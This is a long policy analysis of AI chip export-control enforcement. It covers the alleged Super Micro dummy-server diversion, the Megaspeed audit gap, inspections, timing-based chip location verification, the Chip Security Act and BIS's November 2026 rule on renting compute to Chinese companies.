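Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for honest owners, who already replace failed chips, and BIS could lend them a substitute from a reserve stock. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Some owners may also object to leaving hardware with a foreign government, which could in principle tamper with it. In some newer servers, several GPUs share a board, so a request for one chip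 could take others out of service.

### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of a US server manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, which is widely believed to be Super Micro, and the company is not a defendant.

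A pass-through company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that presented it as the end user, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to the company. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

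The buyer now had no servers to show an inspector. Prosecutors allege that the defendants therefore staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. The Justice Department published photographs of replicas laid out in a rented warehouse for an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer's compliance team.

Some of the same dummies were allegedly reused for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Beforehand, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the brokers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this staging to December 2025 and reports that Sun allegedly also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

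It was possible to find something odd without opening a box. Servers lose value quickly and earn nothing in a warehouse, so a buyer storing thousands of them should be able to say when and where it will install them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays reporting that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON. He points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres have a few hundred megawatts in total. Epoch AI quotes prosecutors' allegation that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use what it bought.

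Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that his sentencing is due on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court had set his trial for 2 November 2026. Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea doesn't establish the other men's guilt. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court.

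Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry announced on 13 November that it had also been investigating Super Micro, and complained that the company had cooperated only to a limited extent. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive. The company has cut ties with all three men.

### What a powered-on check would have changed

An inspector could have detected the replicas by choosing a few boxes, having the servers plugged in and asking each GPU to identify itself by signing a random number. A replica with no working GPU can't do this. A warehouse could probably power one or two servers at a time, which is enough for a sample. Asking the buyer to send back a GPU would also have worked, since the buyer would have had none to send.

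The buyer could have prepared for this test by keeping some genuine servers near the door. But if the inspector chose boxes at random and most held replicas, even a handful of tests would almost certainly find one. To pass reliably, the buyer would have to keep most of the real servers, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

It could also have borrowed genuine servers from another company. Their chips would have passed a basic attestation test, which shows only that Nvidia made the chip. To catch the substitution, the inspector would need a chip register or the seller's records showing who bought each chip.

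At least $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left before the August audit, and the test could not have recovered them. But it could have stopped any later sales by exposing the scheme in August, four months before the dummies were allegedly staged for the Commerce Department. An attestation test a few weeks after the first large delivery would have been more useful than a thorough audit a year later.

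### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

The dispute in the Megaspeed case is over how many chips inspectors found. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to customers including the Chinese company Alibaba. Grunewald notes that such rentals were generally lawful if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. US officials suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China, but Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

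Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. At the sites it visited, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That left about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

A gap of this size doesn't prove smuggling, because some of the chips could have been in warehouses that the auditors hadn't visited or still on their way from the port. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips that Megaspeed diverted therefore starts at zero. For the Super Micro case, where there is an indictment, Epoch AI assumes that at least $1.25 billion of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

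Nvidia's account has changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. Grunewald adds that Nvidia later claimed to have identified "substantially" all of them, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it "counted every one".

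Bloomberg also found problems with the records behind these claims. Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually had. If auditors used a list that left out the same chips, they could have found every chip on it and still missed 50,000. This might explain how Nvidia reported in November that nothing was missing, though nobody has confirmed this. Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

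A list of serial numbers for each site would settle much of this. BIS could compare it with the import records and send someone to a few of the warehouses. With only a total, an outsider can't tell whether the auditors counted the same server twice, accepted a sealed box as a server or never visited a building.

### Resistance to inspection, and what followed

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed some months before that audit. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped in June 2025 after it met resistance when trying to inspect some equipment. Some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the decision, and Huang said he learned of it afterwards.

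A company can have good reasons to keep servers in boxes while it waits for a building or an electricity connection, but an inspector can verify little about a closed box beyond its label. Sales contracts could therefore give the inspector a right to open any box, with the seller paying to repack it, and a refusal could automatically suspend further deliveries.

A refusal should also be reported to BIS quickly. Huang couldn't immediately tell the senators whether Nvidia had reported its concerns to the Commerce Department at the time. The department had already opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). In June 2025, the month of the halt, federal agents checked Megaspeed's premises in person and interviewed an executive. The Justice Department then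 took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The halt may not have kept new chips from reaching Megaspeed. Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the halt. Nvidia says its ban on sales and shipments remains in place, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. The November imports alone don't show that Nvidia broke its ban, because Megaspeed also bought through a server builder and may have ordered the chips earlier. But to stop a customer that has refused an inspection from buying more chips, a no-sale list needs to cover the whole sales network, including servers already on order.

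Senators also reminded Huang of a November 2025 interview in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion" to China. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he now accepts that smugglers have taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed did so and is still investigating. The Justice Department is also still investigating.

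"We found no diversion" can mean that auditors tested a random sample of chips at every site, or that they visited the sites the customer offered and saw nothing wrong. A public statement based on an inspection should give the number of chips expected, found and tested.

### How many inspections BIS can carry out

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. In the early 2020s it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, covering every kind of controlled product, not only AI chips. An officer who can confirm the location of one machine tool in an afternoon might need a week for a large data centre, so BIS could probably inspect fewer chip sites a year than the number of checks suggests.

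Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2024. The administration has requested more than twice as much for 2027, $450 million, but that has to pay for licensing and rule-writing as well as inspections. The request is about a tenth of the reported value of Megaspeed's imports. Avellar and Grunewald also cite outdated technology as an obstacle, and more inspectors would achieve little if they had to assemble each list of serial numbers by hand.

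Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said he worries that the smuggling it catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga quote him in a letter to the commerce secretary, which the U.S. Senate (2026) published the day after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. They cite the dummy servers and ask the department to require technical safeguards against diversion without waiting for Congress to pass their Chip Security Act. That bill would require exported chips to verify their location, so BIS could send its inspectors where the location signals look wrong.

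### Private auditors, and who should pay them

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS also accredit private auditors to carry out inspections. The exporter could do some other checks itself, such as reviewing export documents, but they name only BIS and accredited auditors for inspections.

The Super Micro case supports that restriction. The manufacturer audited its customer, but prosecutors allege that a co-founder and a senior employee worked with the customer to deceive the compliance team. Senior insiders may know when an audit is coming, what the auditors will look at and which explanations they tend to accept. A seller may also visit for a different purpose. Epoch AI quotes a report that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to check the installation.

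If the exporter or data centre chooses and pays a private auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because it may lose the client by finding missing chips. An auditor known for opening boxes could get less work than one who accepts photographs. BIS would then receive many clean reports and might inspect less itself, which could be worse than having no private auditors.

The best way to keep auditors independent is to have companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Companies would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and BIS would assign auditors at random, repeat some inspections itself and withdraw accreditation from anyone who missed something obvious. Esther Duflo and other economists tested a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit.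 When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

Chip auditors would have a harder job than factory auditors in some ways. Servers, unlike a factory's chimney, can be moved the day after an audit, so BIS would have to repeat an inspection within days to learn whether the first auditor did it properly. Much more money is also at stake. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 Megaspeed chips were worth about $1.7 billion, enough to fund a bribe far larger than an auditor's fees over a whole career. Sending two auditors from different firms would make bribery harder, and if one of the tests is an attestation, the signed replies go to BIS, where someone who wasn't in the building can check them.

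## Checking a chip's location from a distance

Once a chip is running and connected to a network, an auditor can check roughly where it is without visiting. The check works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message sent from Singapore within a few thousandths of a second, it can't be in China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares GPS with timing a chip's replies. GPS is more precise, placing a device within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and smugglers could fake them for about $200. Timing narrows a chip's location only to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but the auditor measures the delay directly and doesn't have to trust a position that the chip reports.

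### How the reply time limits the distance

A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, starts a clock and asks the chip to sign a new random number. The chip's signature is called an attestation. When it arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A nearer computer can't answer in the chip's place because it doesn't have the chip's signing key.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms). Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and one of the H100s in the Malaysian order replies after 5 ms. The signal had at most 2.5 ms to travel each way:

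2.5 ms × 200 km per ms = 500 km

The chip is therefore within 500 km of Singapore, which is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
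| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

Real replies take longer than this because cables don't run in straight lines, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but these delays make a slow reply weak evidence that it is far away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection might take 30 ms to reply, and so might a chip in Shenzhen. The auditor should retest a chip that replies slowly, and send an inspector if its replies stay slow.

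### Adding more landmarks

The area within 500 km of Singapore also includes part of Indonesia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same chip within 2 ms, the chip must be within 200 km of that city too. This rules out Singapore and leaves part of Malaysia and a strip of the Sumatran coast.

A later document with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out a full procedure based on interviews with seven professors. The operator rents landmark servers from cloud companies in countries that import many AI chips, placing more of them near the borders of restricted countries. The landmarks time messages to each other to measure how delay relates to distance on the local networks. The operator then uses these measurements to draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay. This gives a smaller radius than the speed of light alone,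 but only about 95% of the measured pairs fall under the curve, so the test can wrongly reject a truthfully reported location if the chip has an unusual connection.

Chip owners have to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls. Each landmark typically times 20 messages and keeps the fastest time, since congestion can only slow a reply. The operator uses the distances from all the landmarks to estimate the chip's probable region. It repeats the test over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

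Researchers have used such methods to locate computers to within about 100 km, with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles (32 km) at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell the data centre named in a licence from another one across town. Some borders are also difficult. Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is only about 250 km from Taipei, so a landmark in Taipei can rule out Fuzhou only if the chip replies within 2.5 ms.

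### What a reply does not show

A chip can't reply to a landmark while it is packed in a crate. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly went to China without ever running at the buyer's site, so no landmark would have recorded them there and later detected a move. But if the sales contract had required every chip to answer a landmark within, say, 60 days of delivery, thousands of missing replies would have given the manufacturer a reason to investigate well before its audit.

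A chip may also fail to respond for innocent reasons. It may be broken, stored as a spare, or on a network that its owner deliberately keeps off the internet. But a smuggler in China can block the landmarks, and the auditor learns nothing about where the chip is. To interpret a missing response, the auditor needs a chip register that also shows which chips are offline.

A reply also doesn't show who is using the chip, which is partly why Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context. But if a chip is supposed to be in Singapore and isn't, that matters regardless of who is using it.

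### Making the check harder to defeat

Smugglers could try to make a chip seem nearer by using unusually fast connections, hide its position by slowing its replies, or interfere with the landmarks or the chip's key. Most of the countermeasures change how the operator runs the test and interprets the results.

The safest way to guard against fast connections is to calculate distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, which no link can exceed. A 5 ms reply then puts the chip within 750 km of Singapore instead of 500, and a reply from Shenzhen would still take at least 17 ms. The measured curve gives a smaller region but is easier to cheat, because it assumes that the chip's connection is no faster than the ones the landmarks measured. For chips that should be in Malaysia, the auditor can accept the larger radius. Near the Chinese border, the auditor might have to rely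 on the curve or add satellite positioning with signed signals, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS.

Slowing a chip's replies only enlarges the region where the chip could be, so it can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that an extremely large region, perhaps the whole globe, could itself be a warning sign for regulators. The operator could set a maximum delay and test a chip again whenever its reply takes longer.

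Comparing a chip with its neighbours also helps. The 10,000 H100s in the Malaysian order are in one building and probably share an internet connection, so their replies should take about the same time. If they all slow down on the same afternoon, the most likely cause is the network. If 100 of them suddenly take 30 ms while the rest still take 8 ms, somebody may have moved those 100.

The operator can protect the landmarks by spreading them across several cloud companies and combining the results with a method that still works if a few give false measurements. Protecting the key depends mostly on the chip's design. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. Most GPUs can't run the whole exchange with a landmark, so an ordinary processor in the server handles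 it for them. That processor should be able to pass on the GPU's signed messages but not create them, because otherwise the test would locate only the processor.

IAPS expects that combining location checks with a central register would make large-scale cheating impractical for most smugglers other than governments. That is good enough against commercial smugglers, such as a trading company in Kuala Lumpur, but inspectors checking a government's own chips under an international agreement would need to rely more on site visits.

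### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary working prototype of this technique for the H100 AI chip. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as its landmarks. The prototype shows that an H100 can respond in this way, but not how many false alarms thousands of chips would produce over a year or how well the method would withstand a determined smuggler.

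Nvidia has since developed its own software. In late 2025, an Nvidia official described it as an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The company planned to start with its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The software became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program that collects data on the GPUs in their servers and sends it to a cloud service managed by Nvidia. The program supports the H100's generation, but it includes attestation only for Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin chips. An auditor using Fleet Intelligence to check the H100s in the Malaysian order would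 therefore lack the signed proof that makes the timing test hard to cheat.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, though not all of those are Nvidia's.

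Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during BIS audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. The requirement would apply to companies that rent out chips, such as Megaspeed. It would be less effective against a front company that claims to be buying for its own use, unless Nvidia extends it to all foreign buyers.

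Nvidia also runs the software and the service that receives the data, and it has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by operating some landmarks itself, or by asking Nvidia for the signed replies and measured delays instead of its conclusions.

### What the checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip, would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark range matches the figures Transformer cites from IAPS of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each a year. The summary of the 2024 IAPS paper gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. That wouldn't pay for even 100 servers at $25,000 each for one year, so the estimate must be based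 on a smaller or cheaper network.

Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the trade in smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers diverted more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 each, they would be worth about $11 billion. But the published costs cover only the firmware and the servers. Data centres would also have to change their networks and answer questions about chips that don't respond, and BIS would need staff to investigate the alerts.

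Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who studied these methods at CSET with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and timed replies currently meet all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. The researchers still consider inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results, and Feldgoise says timed replies have serious limitations.

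The CSET researchers disagree with Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for return requests because they find mail-in inspections not secure enough. The disagreement probably matters less if BIS requests returns only for chips whose replies were already suspicious, since it can then follow up with a visit.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. The original text would have given companies 180 days after enactment to add location verification to exported AI chips. According to CSIS, the bill also allowed for other measures, including software-based authentication, and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

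The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Committee approval only sends a bill on to the full House, so accounts saying that Congress passed it that day are wrong. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, this version also requires chip makers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

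*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, but it could also consist of periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so the Commerce Department could implement the Act without timing any replies.

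Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a company could prepare for the audits. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case make this a serious weakness. Rehman also considers the one-year limit too long, though the department could act sooner. The provision applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would apparently not cover chips already installed abroad until they changed hands.

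The bill gained support in November 2026, when reports about Megaspeed put Nvidia under scrutiny. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan effort to attach it and other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it on 3 December, and that the chip bills had changed very little.

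As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was due to be part of the final defence bill, but Congress had not released the bill's final text or passed it. The bill looked likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the defence spending.

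### The arguments over chip tracking

Supporters argue that location checks would let the United States export more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says broad restrictions hinder smuggling but push buyers towards Chinese alternatives, while generous exports make large-scale diversion easier. If BIS could see that chips had stayed in Malaysia, it could approve more sales there. The argument is fairly convincing for established data-centre companies, but BIS would still need another way to deal with rented access to chips.

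Supporters also say the checks would protect customers' privacy. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that timing a chip's replies would reveal nothing about what a customer does with it, or even exactly where it is. This is true of the basic timing test, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also monitors the health and configuration of the GPUs. A customer could reasonably accept the test and object to the software.

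The chip industry initially objected to the tracking requirements on grounds of cost and feasibility. In July 2025, two industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, called them "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics of the original 180-day deadline also pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. Supporters replied that a firmware update would be enough because of the existing key, and IAPS estimated that the update could take as little as six months.

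Nvidia, a member of the association, was apparently less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia has now promised to require location software from foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. How accurate the software is and how many false alarms it causes are still fair questions.

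Nvidia also worries that foreign customers who believe American chips send information to the US government may buy from Huawei once its chips are good enough. The company has also argued against building GPUs with back doors or "kill switches", which shut a chip down remotely. Neither timing replies nor the Act requires these features. However, any new code that communicates with outside servers needs protection against hackers, and customers have to trust whoever can update it.

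Chinese officials treat tracking itself as a security risk. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. An independent laboratory could examine the firmware to see what it sends, and Nvidia's publication of the Fleet Intelligence program's source code helps a little, but neither would guarantee that a later update was harmless. China also has an interest in opposing a system that would expose the smuggling of chips to Chinese companies, but that doesn't make the technical concern unreasonable.

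Sellers and buyers in third countries worry about delays as well as surveillance. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told CRN that honest customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He warned against "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get their chips approved, which is close to the bargain that supporters of the Act have in mind.

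In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether other countries can accept chips that the United States could track and disable. The Act doesn't require the power to disable them, but the worry has some basis, because IAPS discusses chips that would stop working or slow down if nobody could verify their location. The later procedure recommends such penalties only after thorough testing. Until then, a data centre in Malaysia would have good reason to ask for a contract under which a failed check leads to an inspection but can't shut down its servers during a training run.

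## Auditing rented computing power

All 10,000 H100s in the Malaysian order could pass every location check in Kuala Lumpur while a company in Hangzhou used them. The company's engineers would upload their code and download the finished model over the internet, without moving any chips. To find out who is using the chips, an auditor has to trace contracts and accounts rather than shipments.

### From the building's owner to the tenant's parent company

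Suppose the Malaysian company leases 200 of its servers, or 1,600 H100s, to a cloud firm in Singapore. The cloud firm sells half of that capacity to a broker, which resells it to a small software company whose parent is in Hangzhou.

| Company | What it passes on | Record that names the next company |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Space, power and cooling | Lease |
| Owner of the servers | Use of 1,600 chips | Capacity contract |
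| Cloud firm | Use of 800 chips | Invoice to the broker |
| Broker | Accounts on those 800 chips | The broker's customer list |
| Software company | The finished model | Group accounts or a business register |

The parent company's name can stay hidden even if every firm is honest. Each firm knows its own customer, and the cloud firm can truthfully tell an auditor that it sells to a broker in Singapore.

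It can also be unclear who controls the servers. Grunewald relays reports that Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented chips to it, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. A customer that can seize its supplier's business for missing a loan payment has more power over the servers than an ordinary customer, so an auditor should read the loan agreements as well as the share register.

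### How much Chinese companies rent

Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. An auditor would want separate figures for each, because a cloud firm's customer records can show only the remotely accessed chips.

Megaspeed's purchases give some idea of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, over three times the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025. But not all 136,000 can be counted as rented to Chinese companies, because Nvidia's auditors initially failed to find about 50,000.

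Some chips may also be both smuggled and rented. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, adding an estimate of smuggled chips to an estimate of rented ones would count these servers twice.

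Licence applications under the November 2026 rule may provide better figures, because data centres with large Chinese tenants now have to identify themselves to BIS or break the rule.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. Katten lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. China here includes Hong Kong.

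A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The software company in the example is therefore Chinese, although it has a Singaporean address and might employ only Singaporeans. A Malaysian company does not become Chinese because its engineer logs in from a hotel in Shanghai. Suppliers must also find out whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly controls a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight read this as covering more than ownership, and the Alibaba loan suggests why BIS might want the broader test.

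The rule also covers computing power provided "for" a restricted company. According to the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, this includes computing power provided to a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The rule calls these "super intelligence" models, a term that also covers the software behind shopping recommendations. On a broad reading, a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s could put its data centre at risk of breaking the rule by selling one chatbot subscription to a company in Shenzhen. A narrow reading would cover only models trained on a Chinese company's behalf, but a tenant could then avoid the rule by training the model first and finding a Chinese buyer later. Until BIS clarifies which reading applies, a cloud firm should at least ask large tenants whether they have already agreed to supply the model to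 anyone.

The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation, according to National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale adds that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, with no exception for data centres run by American companies. An American cloud company can therefore bring servers into Malaysia without one of the new five-country licences but still need BIS's permission before renting 95 of them to a Chinese tenant.

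### Which chips count towards the threshold

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", even if the link is purely digital, so a cloud firm can't avoid the threshold by splitting a tenant's chips between them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

It is less clear how to treat several Chinese tenants at one site. Suppose two unrelated companies rent 600 H100s each. Katten advise operators to track capacity for each customer group, which would put each tenant at 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold. WilmerHale say BIS counts the access that "companies" covered by the rule receive at a site, which could mean combining the two tenants for a total of 19 million. Morrison Foerster encourage the industry to comment on how capacity is added up. In the meantime, a cautious auditor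 would calculate both totals.

A larger gap arises when a tenant rents from several suppliers. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected cloud firms, for a total of 119 million TPP, without any of the data centres crossing the threshold. The sites might count as linked if the tenant connected them with its own software, but the cloud firms would have trouble detecting this.

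BIS also says an older control applies in some cases below the threshold. According to Holland & Knight, BIS holds that exporters have always needed a licence to supply chips for a data centre where a restricted company is the purchaser or remotely uses more than half of the computing power. A site with 500 H100s would be covered if one Chinese tenant used 300 of them. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and many operators had presumably relied on its earlier advice that renting out computing power fell outside its rules.

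### Ninety days for existing tenants

A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The rule doesn't define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect that the word refers to more than 12 million TPP.

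The operator has to obtain the licence in that time, not just apply for it, so it could lose a tenant if BIS decides slowly. The operator might also refuse to cooperate. BIS can respond by cutting off its supply of new chips, which matters much more to a company planning to expand than to one that already has all the servers it wants.

Katten point out that the rule and its preamble conflict on recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems if the supplier reports the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. But under the preamble, operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advise companies to confirm the exemption is available before relying on it.

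The exemption's "exclusively" condition is hard to audit because the same GPUs can recommend shoes during the day and train a chatbot at night. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. Power records could help, since a shop's recommender should be busiest when people are shopping, whereas a training run draws about as much power at four in the morning as it does during the day. But recommenders also need training, so high power use at night is only a reason to ask what was running.

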